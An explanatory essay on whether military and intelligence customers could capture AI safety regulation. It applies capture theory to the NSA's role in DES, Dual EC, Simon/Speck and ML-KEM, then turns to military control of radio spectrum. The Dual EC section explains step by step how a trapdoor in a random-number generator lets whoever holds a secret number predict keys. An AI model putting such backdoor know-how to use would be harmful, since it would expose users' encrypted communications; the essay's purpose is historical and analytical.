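# Can Defense Customers Capture AI Safety Regulation?

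## What would it mean for defense customers to capture AI safety rules?

Regulatory capture is the process by which a special interest bends the rules for an activity to serve itself instead of the public. Suspicion usually falls on the regulated company, such as a railroad or an airline. In artificial intelligence, it falls on the few developers that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Defense customers, meaning military and intelligence agencies that buy or use a product and also have a say in the rules for it, get less attention. They can influence AI rules as buyers, and in the United States they help work out how the government tests AI systems. Some AI laws do not cover these agencies' use of AI at all.

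"Rules" here include more than statutes. Much of what governs frontier models in the United States consists of voluntary technical standards, contract terms, and evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Whoever designs an evaluation has a large say in what counts as safe, so capture could happen in a testing laboratory as easily as in a legislature.

### Where the idea comes from

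The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its modern form in 1971 with *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler listed what an industry might want from the government's power to compel people, which companies lack: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on rival products, and help with fixing prices. Barriers often benefit an industry more than subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it, while a limit on entry keeps the gain with existing firms.

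Trucks were one of Stigler's main examples. By the early 1930s every US state limited their size and weight, and the railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to them, had reason to want those limits low. Stigler compared the limits across states and found they were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, so that trucks took less of the railroads' business. Texas and Louisiana favored the railroads more openly, limiting trucks that served two or more railroad stations to 7,000 pounds of cargo while allowing 14,000 for trucks that served only one.

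The railroads in this story were outsiders who used the truckers' rules against the truckers. So the founding article already had room for a captor other than the regulated firm, and Stigler wrote of an industry "or other group of like-minded people" using the state for its purposes. (He did not write of "capture". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article.)

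Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this sets far too low a bar for alleging capture, because every regulation redistributes money and so has winners. Their definition requires intent and action by the special interest, and they base a three-part test on it. The accuser should first give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to prove wrong. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the special interest. Finally, the accuser should show that the special interest deliberately pushed for this shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

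Carpenter and Moss set a high standard for proving capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, because the commission would in time come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted capture. The case they consider closest to meeting the full standard is US airline regulation, where the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline between 1938 and the time Stigler wrote. Even there, they say, it remains hard to prove that the industry's own actions caused the policy.

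They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the special interest makes a rule worse, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a complete replacement. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. They use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an interest gets rules loosened or left unenforced, whereas the industries Stigler described mostly wanted more rules. Corrosive capture is probably more relevant to AI, which has few binding rules so far.

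### Developers as the standard suspects

Most research on AI capture treats companies as the captors. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024 about industry influence in the United States. They defined capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, and stressed that influence alone does not qualify. The experts mostly feared weak regulation or none. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10, and information management in nine. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at that point, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had.

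Later work is less restrained. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) draws 27 patterns of corporate capture from news articles around large AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can document attempts at influence, but the Carpenter and Moss test requires more evidence to establish what those attempts caused.

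Other writers consider captors besides the developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator could also be captured by groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, including universities, lawyers and media companies. Carpenter and Moss use "regulated industry" as a convenient shorthand, and note that labor unions or activists could be captors too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any special interest and any form of state intervention. The theory therefore does not rule out capture by a government agency.

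### The American agencies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a civilian agency in the U.S. Commerce Department that develops technical standards and guidelines, most of them voluntary for private companies. NIST houses the unit that tests frontier models. That unit began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

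The Defense Department runs the armed forces and buys their equipment. A 2025 executive order gave it the secondary title "Department of War" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War*, 2025), and the House has voted to put that name into law (AP, *House votes for Department of War renaming as part of an annual defense bill*, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, both breaks into foreign communications and protects American ones, and these two jobs can conflict.

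### What changes when the captor is a customer

A big enough customer can write the rule it wants into a contract, whereas a company that wants a different rule has to persuade somebody. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* describes the Defense Department as the federal government's biggest technology buyer, with contract requirements that can become de facto rules beyond military systems. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) makes a similar point about the department's procurement regulations, which impose safety, performance and reporting duties on suppliers. These terms can raise or lower standards. The department is close to a monopsony (a single dominant buyer that can dictate terms) for nuclear submarines, but its hold over AI developers should be weaker because they have a vast civilian market.

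Knowledge matters as much as money in regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* names fast innovation, concentrated resources and an information gap between industry and regulator as conditions that favor capture, because officials who know they lack information turn for help to people with a stake in the outcome. Defense agencies have a different kind of information advantage. They know how foreign intelligence services attack computer systems and which details of a weapon design are dangerous, and a civilian official without a security clearance cannot check what they say. Funding is also unequal. CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), while the defense bill that AP reported on incorporated a request for $1.15 trillion in national-security spending.

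The most important difference between a defense agency and a company is that the agency has a public purpose. When an oil company asks for a favorable rule, an analyst can separate its profit from the public's welfare and compare the two. National defense is part of the public's welfare, so an agency that resists a disclosure rule can argue, sometimes correctly, that the public is safer without it.

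Stigler examined a similar argument for limits on US oil imports, which were officially justified by the need for enough domestic oil in a war. The limits cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. Stigler observed that if defense were the real aim, a tariff would have served it more cheaply, because the Treasury would have kept the profits that the limits gave to refiners. Carpenter and Moss criticize him for inferring motives from effects, and the comparison doesn't prove who wanted what. But people without access to secrets can still probe a national security claim this way, by asking whether a less costly measure would have served the same purpose.

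An agency acting in good faith can also judge risk differently from the public. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished individual risk, which now means one person's yearly chance of death, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many. In his view, military organizations and autocratic governments rely too heavily on societal risk, while democracies use a mix of the two. A military planner might therefore accept an error rate that a hospital or an airline would refuse, and consider that responsible.

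### Four routes

A defense customer can help write the standard. The NSA's long involvement in civilian cryptography is a precedent. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) gives the current example of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which tasks the Defense Department, the office of the intelligence director, NIST and CAISI with refining the department's responsible-AI frameworks and issuing an intelligence-community standard on AI assurance. The plan assigns this work openly, and the work concerns the agencies' own systems, but the worry is that the resulting standards could spread to civilian ones. Khlaaf and Myers West note that military safety-engineering standards can set precedents for civilian safety-critical systems, and that civilian standards also influence military ones.

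A defense customer can also block a rule that somebody else wants. For example, an armed service whose radars use a band of radio frequencies may object when civilian officials propose opening the band to phone companies, and a long enough objection works like a veto. This leaves little trace because the public has no rule to compare with what might have been.

A different problem arises when a buyer judges its own purchase, because no lobbying is needed to bias the result. Suppose a military service spends ten years and several billion dollars on a missile, then runs the trials that decide whether it works. The buyer and the judge share a chain of command, and every officer in it knows the consequences of a failed trial. Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government review of the most capable AI models before release, raises the question of who should judge them.

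The last route is exemption. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national-security purposes. Carpenter and Moss give some reason for caution about calling this capture, since they think deregulation approved by voters and legislators is less likely to meet their definition than deregulation by an agency on its own initiative. A parliament that debates a military exemption and votes for it may have decided that other law should govern the military. The case for calling it capture would be stronger if ministries had obtained the exemption out of view, or if agencies later stretched it to cover civilian products they use.

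Three of these routes run through government, where defense customers differ most from developers. None of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that companies were seeking capture through governance structures at the time, whereas a defense customer already holds a position within those structures.

### Telling influence from capture

Security agencies ought to have some influence on AI safety rules. They understand certain dangers better than anyone else in government, and a civilian test for cyberattack or chemical-weapons risk would be worse without their help. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists coordination with the Defense Department and the intelligence community on evaluation methods as part of CAISSI's job. Officials from those agencies who attend the meetings are doing what the government has openly asked of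 them. Wei and colleagues similarly accept the participation of companies, which they consider inevitable and often useful.

An accuser would also need evidence of why a defense customer objected to a rule. Suppose a civilian standards body drafts a guideline that asks developers to publish every serious software flaw their models find. An intelligence agency objects, and the final version drops the request. The agency may have feared that publication would let criminals exploit the flaws before anyone could repair them, or it may have wanted the flaws left open because it uses them to break into foreign networks. The public record fits both explanations, and the agency would have had a motive to object either way.

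Several kinds of evidence could help show whether the agency's stated concern was its real one. One is whether the agency accepted a narrower fix, such as warning the software's maker privately and publishing some months later. As in Stigler's tariff example, if the milder measure would have met the stated concern and the agency fought it anyway, that concern looks less like the real one. It also matters whether independent specialists who saw the argument found it sound, and whether the agency objected in its own name or through someone else. Internal documents would be better evidence than any of these. The accuser would still have to show that the agency's objection made the difference, because software companies might have defeated the same request on their own.

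That last complication will be common in AI. Wei and colleagues found companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, so developers may be behind a weak rule that is justified by national security. Khlaaf and Myers West blame AI companies and some AI safety organizations for lowering safety thresholds even for defense systems, which would make the military closer to a victim of capture than its cause.

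The Carpenter and Moss test also needs some adjustment before it fits a public agency. It requires that the special interest knowingly push regulation away from the public interest, and few intelligence officials would describe their work that way. Under a strict reading, no agency that sincerely believed in its mission would meet the test. A more workable reading would still require deliberate action but let outsiders judge the public interest. Capture would occur when an agency set out to change a rule, the change served its own operations, and the justification failed under outside scrutiny. The agency's sincerity would then affect how much blame it deserved, but would not settle whether capture had occurred.

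The degree of capture also matters. A testing program that spends too much time on military concerns and too little on consumer harms might still catch dangerous models, so it would be only weakly captured and worth trying to repair. If an agency certifies to hospitals that a system is secure while knowing of a way to break in, the certificate could be worse than none, because the hospitals would relax their own precautions.

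Classification makes capture by defense customers harder to prove. Carpenter and Moss observe that claims of capture often leave out action and intent because industry's efforts are hard to document. Defense agencies can also classify their records, which can make disclosing them a crime. Leaks, court cases and declassified files can provide the missing evidence, sometimes decades after a rule took effect. Until then, an accusation that a current AI rule was captured may be plausible but far from proven.

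## How did the NSA influence civilian cryptography standards?

Cryptography has the longest record of a defense agency working on civilian technical rules. The NSA both protects US government communications and spies on foreign ones. These jobs conflict here because Americans and foreigners buy products that use the same US standards. Since the 1970s, congressional investigators, leakers and people filing document requests have made public much of what the agency did.

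### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, wanted one encryption method for all of the government's unclassified data. It asked the NSA to help evaluate candidates. A call for proposals in 1973 drew few responses, but IBM submitted a cipher after a second call in 1974. The bureau chose IBM's design after consulting the NSA and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

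Some computer scientists suspected that the NSA had made IBM shorten the secret key so that the agency could search through every possible key. They also suspected a hidden weakness in the S-boxes, the small lookup tables that do much of the scrambling. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), an unclassified summary of a classified study, concluded that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. It also found that IBM had made all the decisions itself and had agreed that the key was long enough for commercial use.

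The final key had 56 bits. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 quadrillion, and an attacker can try them one after another. Removing a bit halves the number of possible keys, so searching all 56-bit keys takes 1/256 as long as searching all 64-bit keys.

At a workshop in August 1976, bureau officials said their existing machines would need 17,000 years to try every key. Most participants thought a special-purpose machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and need another six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

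In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, settled the argument with a machine called Deep Crack, which it built in under a year for less than $250,000. Deep Crack tried 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a test message in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. A complete search would have taken nine and a half days, or more than six years for a 64-bit key. In January 1999, EFF and a worldwide network of computers cracked another test message in just under 23 hours (EFF 1999).

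The S-boxes in DES were stronger than outsiders knew. In each of its 16 rounds, DES combines part of the message with bits of the key and feeds the result through eight S-boxes, lookup tables that each take in six bits and put out four. If an analyst encrypts two messages with a known difference between them, the key affects both in the same way, so it cancels out when the analyst compares the two inputs to an S-box. If the S-box often turns a particular input difference into the same output difference, the analyst can follow that difference through the rounds and work back to bits of the key. The cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir publicly developed this attack, called differential cryptanalysis, around 1990.

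Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, disclosed that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. One design rule was that, of the 32 pairs of inputs that share any given difference, no more than eight could produce the same output difference. An attacker's guess about a single S-box would therefore be right at most a quarter of the time, and the attack has to get past many S-boxes in a row. As a result, Biham and Shamir's attack needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted by a machine that holds the victim's key.

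After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons for the design of the DES S-boxes secret, because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis and lost the United States an advantage over other countries. The secrecy looked like evidence of a trapdoor, but it hid a design that strengthened the cipher against that attack. Coppersmith had helped design the S-boxes and admitted to strong opinions about them, but the tables were public, and outsiders had already worked out several of the design rules from them.

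Strong S-boxes and a short key left key search as the cipher's main weakness, and few organizations besides the NSA had enough computing power to exploit it. That could explain why the NSA favored both, although this is an inference. The agency also recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, which would have been strange advice if it thought foreign governments could break the cipher.

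Most of the scientists whom the Senate investigators consulted expected DES to be adequate for at least five to ten years. By 1998 it had been in use for 21 years, and according to EFF, which was campaigning against the policy, the government was still pressing companies not to use anything stronger. An industry count that EFF cited found DES in 281 foreign and 466 American products, between a third and half of the market. The people using those products bore the risk, but it is impossible to say how many of them lost anything, because an eavesdropper who copies a message and decrypts it elsewhere leaves no trace.

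### The Computer Security Act and the 1989 memorandum

A 1984 presidential directive extended the NSA's reach to sensitive but unclassified government information. Legislators objected to a military intelligence agency setting rules for civilian offices, and Congress tried to settle who was in charge with the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act made the Bureau of Standards, soon renamed NIST, responsible for security standards for civilian systems that held such information, and the NSA kept an advisory role.

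In 1989 NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the NSA back some of the authority it had lost under the Computer Security Act of 1987. The memorandum created a working group, with three members from each agency, to review security techniques for sensitive unclassified systems before NIST made them public. NIST still issued the standards, but the NSA saw proposals before anyone else outside NIST and could use the group to delay those it disliked.

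The memorandum was not secret, and members of Congress criticized it the same year. It harmed outsiders who relied on NIST for independent judgment, although it is hard to tie a particular weak product to the document. The NSA's influence also rested on its expertise, which Congress could not legislate away. In 1978 the Senate investigators had reported that the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, saw the NSA as the government's only source of competent advice on cryptology. NIST faced the same shortage of expertise when the NSA offered it a random-number generator.

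### Dual EC and its trapdoor

Encryption software needs numbers that nobody can guess. Some become secret keys, and others are sent unencrypted to label a session. A pseudorandom number generator produces many such numbers from a small amount of true randomness. It keeps a secret internal state, which it updates at every step and uses to calculate its output. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later output, including keys.

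In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four pseudorandom number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and its output was slightly biased. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the generator's history through emails and drafts that NIST later released. The standard listed NIST's Elaine Barker and John Kelsey as its authors, and as far as Bernstein and colleagues know, no document published at the time named the NSA as the source of Dual EC. Kelsey has since said that the NSA supplied it. In a draft section on the security of generators like Dual EC, he had asked for help from "the NSA guys" and written, "I'm really blowing smoke here."

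Dual EC works on an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a large set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a point P to itself s times gives another point, sP. Calculating sP from s is quick, but going back from sP to s is, as far as anyone publicly knows, infeasible on a curve of this size. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. Write x( ) for the first coordinate of a point. When the secret state is s₁, the generator calculates two things:

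- its output, r₁ = x(s₁Q), with the first 16 bits cut off
- its next state, s₂ = x(s₁P)

An ordinary eavesdropper who sees r₁ can't recover s₁ or s₂. But because P and Q lie on the same curve, some number d exists for which P = dQ, and whoever made the points may know it. That person can do the following:

1. Take 30 bytes of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them give the first coordinate of a real point on the curve.
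2. For the correct guess, the resulting point R is s₁Q.
3. Multiply R by d. Since dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ), and dQ is P, the answer is s₁P.
4. Take the first coordinate of s₁P, which is s₂, the generator's next state.

For example, suppose d is 5 and the secret state is 7. The eavesdropper has the point 7Q but does not know the 7. Since P is 5Q, multiplying 7Q by 5 gives 35Q, which is 7P. The eavesdropper can therefore get from one output to the next state without learning the current one, and can use a few more bytes of output to check which guess was right.

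A designer could have generated Q by a safer, public method that left nobody able to know d. In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, a cryptographer who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially "the public key for some random private key", that the NSA had "kyboshed" the safer method, and that Johnson was not allowed to discuss it in public.

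A standards committee discussed the trapdoor in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA responded that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own. NIST added instructions for doing so but advised against it. It also kept a rule requiring products to use the NSA's points to get the government's security certification.

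Academics also objected, and two papers in 2006 showed that the bias was worse than the designers had admitted. The obvious fix was to output far fewer bits at each step, which would also have closed the trapdoor, but NIST did not make this change.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had nearly finished a draft standard on random numbers in 2003 when the United States objected to all of it and offered a 153-page replacement that included the same generator, Dual EC. Two years later, ISO published a standard that included Dual EC.

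Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, described the trapdoor publicly at a conference in August 2007. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, report an experiment in which they substituted their own Q, so that they knew the secret number. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door, because they could not know how Q had been chosen. In November, however, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (2007) that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept Dual EC in the standard.

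Most cryptographers then forgot about it until September 2013, when the *New York Times* reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. According to the newspaper, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and the agency had privately called its effort to push the standard internationally "a challenge in finesse". NIST promptly advised against using Dual EC, dropped it from the standard in 2014, and later changed how it develops cryptographic standards.

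By then Dual EC was in dozens of commercial products. RSA Security, whose BSAFE toolkit other firms built into their software, had made it the default generator. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, cited two sources who said RSA had received $10 million in a deal that set this default. That was more than a third of what the relevant RSA division had earned the previous year. RSA denied ever designing or enabling back doors, and GeekWire quoted its statement that it had "never kept this relationship a secret". Several current and former RSA employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company about Dual EC.

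The NSA has said little in its own defense. Richard George, technical director of its defensive branch until 2011, said at a 2014 conference that the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow, and was happy for others to pick their own points. That account is hard to reconcile with the certification rule and the reported payment to RSA.

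The trapdoor also works in practice. Bernstein and colleagues took part in tests on TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The tests used the researchers' own points because the real d is not public. With a small computing cluster, they needed about two seconds to recover the secrets of a connection that used one version of RSA's toolkit, and between one and three hours for one that used Microsoft's software.

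Others may also have exploited the design. Juniper Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008 with its own Q, and has never explained how it made that Q. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorized code in the product. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, compared dozens of versions of the software and found that someone had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. Juniper had claimed that a second generator hid Dual EC's raw output, but that generator never ran because of a programming error. To check their analysis, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted its traffic.

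Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) gives a motive for Juniper's choice of Dual EC. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees said the Defense Department had made certain future contracts depend on it, even though more trusted generators were available. According to two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government made the 2012 change. The Defense Department declined to discuss its dealings with Juniper, and China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence.

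NetScreen's customers included large phone companies and the Defense Department. No victim other than Juniper has come forward, but for about three years someone else may have been able to read traffic that American agencies thought was private.

### Simon, Speck and the ML-KEM dispute

Dual EC made other countries more suspicious of the NSA's proposals. In 2013 the agency published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices such as sensors, and US delegates later asked ISO to standardize them. Delegates from several countries, including US allies, wanted a fuller explanation of the design, and some brought up Dual EC. ISO's cryptography experts rejected the ciphers in 2018, although a different ISO group adopted them for radio tags. Public analysis has found no trapdoor in either family, so the experts may have rejected sound ciphers because they no longer trusted the NSA.

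Members of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes standards for the internet, have since argued over the NSA's power as a buyer. A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve methods that web browsers use to agree on a secret key. In August 2024, NIST standardized a replacement called ML-KEM, which relies on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. A hybrid system runs ML-KEM together with an elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both. The dispute is over an IETF draft that describes how to use ML-KEM alone in TLS.

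Demand for pure ML-KEM comes partly from purchasing rules. CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems, prescribes ML-KEM on its own, according to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026). The IETF draft's most persistent opponent is Daniel Bernstein, the co-author of the Dual EC history. An October 2025 post on Bernstein's blog is subtitled "Can an attacker simply purchase standardization of weakened cryptography?", according to the list of posts in *NSA and IETF, part 9* (cr.yp.to, 2026).

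Supporters answer that the document recommends nothing. The IETF would publish it as "informational" and not mark it as recommended in the official registry, while the hybrid method is marked as recommended and is on the way to becoming a full standard. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, argues that the document only gives a stable description to people who have already decided to use ML-KEM by itself. Products with the standalone option already exist, and standards groups for mobile networks and Wi-Fi have asked for a text to refer to. Using a single algorithm also shortens the exchange of messages and requires fewer parts.

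Opponents think the saving from dropping the hybrid is trivial. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, estimates that the hybrid adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time. The critics worry that spies are recording encrypted traffic now, and that a weakness discovered later in ML-KEM would expose every recorded session that had relied on it alone, though none of them claims that ML-KEM is broken today. Tanja Lange, another co-author of the Dual EC history, expects buyers to take any IETF document as an endorsement, regardless of the registry entry.

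The procedure has caused as much anger as the cryptography. In April 2025 the working group's chairs declared that there was enough support to adopt the draft, and Bernstein appealed. An IETF (2025) review sided with the chairs. At the end of 2025 the chairs found no consensus to publish, but after a third round of comments they announced rough consensus on July 19, 2026, saying that about seven in ten established participants and people with demonstrated expertise were in favor. When a European Commission official asked how they had counted, they declined to release more detail. Ivezic thinks publishing the document is defensible but faults the chairs for giving a fraction and then refusing to explain it. A final round of comments, open to the whole IETF, ended on August 13, and the steering group planned to decide within weeks. By then the draft's security advice cited research on exploiting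 Dual EC.

Civilian dependence on the NSA was evident again in December 2026. On December 2 the agency urged the owners of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. The same day, it joined the White House cyber office and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in announcing that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies said there was no immediate, widespread threat. NIST issued one statement a day later that named no algorithms. Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, had been the most useful source of technical information. Anthropic published a separate lattice result on November 30. dig (2026) explains in *iroh, the NSA and PQC* that this attack needs a quantum computer and far too many resources to be practical against the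 standardized versions. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the undisclosed findings strengthen the case for hybrids.

### Do these episodes count as capture?

DES meets part of Carpenter and Moss's three-part test. The public needed a cipher that would stay secure for as long as people used it, and Senate investigators documented that the NSA persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key. It is less clear whether the shorter key moved the standard away from the public interest in 1977, since most scientists the investigators consulted thought it sufficient for several years. The stronger complaint is that the government kept using DES after computers had become fast enough to break it. At most this was weak capture, because businesses were much safer with DES than with no common standard.

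The 1989 memorandum is harder to classify as capture because it did not weaken any particular standard. It gave the NSA back a role in setting standards that Congress had tried to take away. That is influence, but anyone alleging capture would still need to identify a standard that became worse because of the memorandum. Dual EC is the obvious candidate, though Kelsey's notes suggest that NIST would have relied on the NSA's mathematicians even without the memorandum.

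Dual EC comes closer to full proof of capture than the airline case that Carpenter and Moss consider their best. Users of a random-number generator want unpredictable output, but Dual EC had a mathematical key, d, that could make its output predictable. The NSA designed Dual EC, blocked the safer way of making Q and, according to Menn's sources, paid for its adoption. Nobody outside the agency has shown that the NSA kept d, but the evidence is still strong enough to call this capture. The public would have been better off without Dual EC, though not without the rest of the standard, which contained three sound generators.

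On present evidence, the ML-KEM dispute is a case of open influence. The NSA published its purchasing rules, IETF participants argued in public for more than a year, and hybrids remain the recommended choice. The hybrid's small overhead does count against the NSA, because a buyer worried only about security could have accepted the extra 32 bytes. This conclusion would change if documents showed that the NSA knew of a weakness in ML-KEM when it wrote its purchasing rules.

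## How do military users influence who gets radio spectrum?

The armed forces use radio frequencies that phone companies want, and the law gives the military several ways to keep them. The military usually objects in its own name, whereas the NSA's name did not appear on Dual EC, the flawed random-number generator it supplied for a civilian standard.

Engineers measure radio frequencies in megahertz (MHz, millions of waves per second) and gigahertz (GHz, billions), and regulators divide the range of frequencies, called the spectrum, into bands. Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, and a strong signal can also disturb receivers tuned to a neighboring band. Frequencies between about 1 and 6 GHz travel far and carry a lot of data, so they suit both mobile phones and radar. Little of that range is unused, so a new service usually needs an existing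 user to move, share, or accept some interference.

### Who controls which frequencies

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent agency, licenses spectrum to companies and to state and local governments, often by auction. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, manages the frequencies that federal agencies use. The Defense Department is the biggest of these users, and Adam Candeub, a former acting head of NTIA, called the US military the largest single user of spectrum in the world (Communications Daily, 2024). The federal government keeps 60% of the spectrum between 3 and 8.4 GHz for its own use, according to American Compass' *U.S. Needs More Commercial Spectrum to Lead on AI and Reindustrialization* (2026).

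NTIA manages the military's frequencies and also argues for the military and other federal agencies before the FCC. It takes advice from the Interdepartment Radio Advisory Committee, which dates from 1922 and includes the Army, Navy and Air Force, with one seat each. The committee can't overrule anyone, but its members see proposals early and can object before NTIA settles its position.

Federal agencies get their frequencies without bidding, so they don't lose money on an idle band the way a phone company that paid billions for its license would, and they make no profit by giving one up. If an agency moves, a federal fund repays its costs, which under the U.S. Code can include state-of-the-art replacement systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2026), the FCC must cancel an auction that raises less than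 110% of the federal costs of moving or sharing. If moving a set of radars would cost $10 billion, bidders have to offer at least $11 billion. A high estimate can therefore stop an auction without anyone formally opposing it, and the agency that runs the radars knows most about what moving them would cost.

In 1999 Congress gave the military further protection in section 1062 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2000. When the Defense Department has to surrender a band of which it is a primary user, it can stay until NTIA provides any replacement it needs. The commerce secretary and two Defense Department officials, the secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must also jointly certify to four congressional committees that the replacement is technically comparable and restores the essential capability that the military would lose.

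The three officials have not always used this power to withhold a signature. They signed in January 2015, after the FCC adopted rules in March 2014 opening 1755–1780 MHz to commercial use, according to NTIA's *Joint Letter to Congress Certifying DoD Spectrum Support* (2015). The Defense Department's systems got access to five other bands, which they share with existing users.

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year to set military policy. The armed services committees draft it, while the commerce committees oversee the FCC. The act therefore gives legislators close to the military a regular chance to change spectrum policy, and they used it against a company called Ligado.

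### Ligado and GPS

Starting in 2004, Ligado Networks and its predecessors sought permission to add ground transmitters to a satellite service. The FCC approved a low-power ground network in April 2020. Towers would transmit at 1526–1536 MHz, and users' devices would reply at 1627.5–1637.5 and 1646.5–1656.5 MHz. The main civilian GPS signal lies between those bands, at about 1575 MHz, and is extremely faint by the time it reaches the ground.

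NTIA had opposed the plan for years. The Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Transportation objected to the approval, as did several members of the armed services committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine Report on Ligado Networks* (2022). The FCC had already required Ligado to coordinate with federal agencies, and in January 2021 it refused to put its decision on hold. Earlier that month, on January 1, Congress had added conditions in the annual defense act that made Ligado's service "even more dependent on decisions by DoD", according to the Federal Circuit's *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States* (2026). As a result, Ligado could not use its license without the Defense Department's help.

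The defense act also ordered an independent review by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. An expert committee released its findings in September 2022, and the Academies published them in 2023 as *Analysis of Potential Interference Issues Related to FCC Order 20-48*.

The two sides had measured harm differently. The GPS community wanted to set the limit at the level of interference that lowers a receiver's signal-to-noise ratio by 1 decibel, or about a fifth. Ligado wanted to measure the error in the receiver's reported position. The committee thought neither test was good enough as proposed. Most GPS uses tolerate the loss of 1 decibel, so that limit would forbid a lot of harmless transmission. Position error misses some failures. The main study that used it averaged errors over three minutes, which could hide a short loss of signal that ruins a survey or disrupts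 airport landing equipment.

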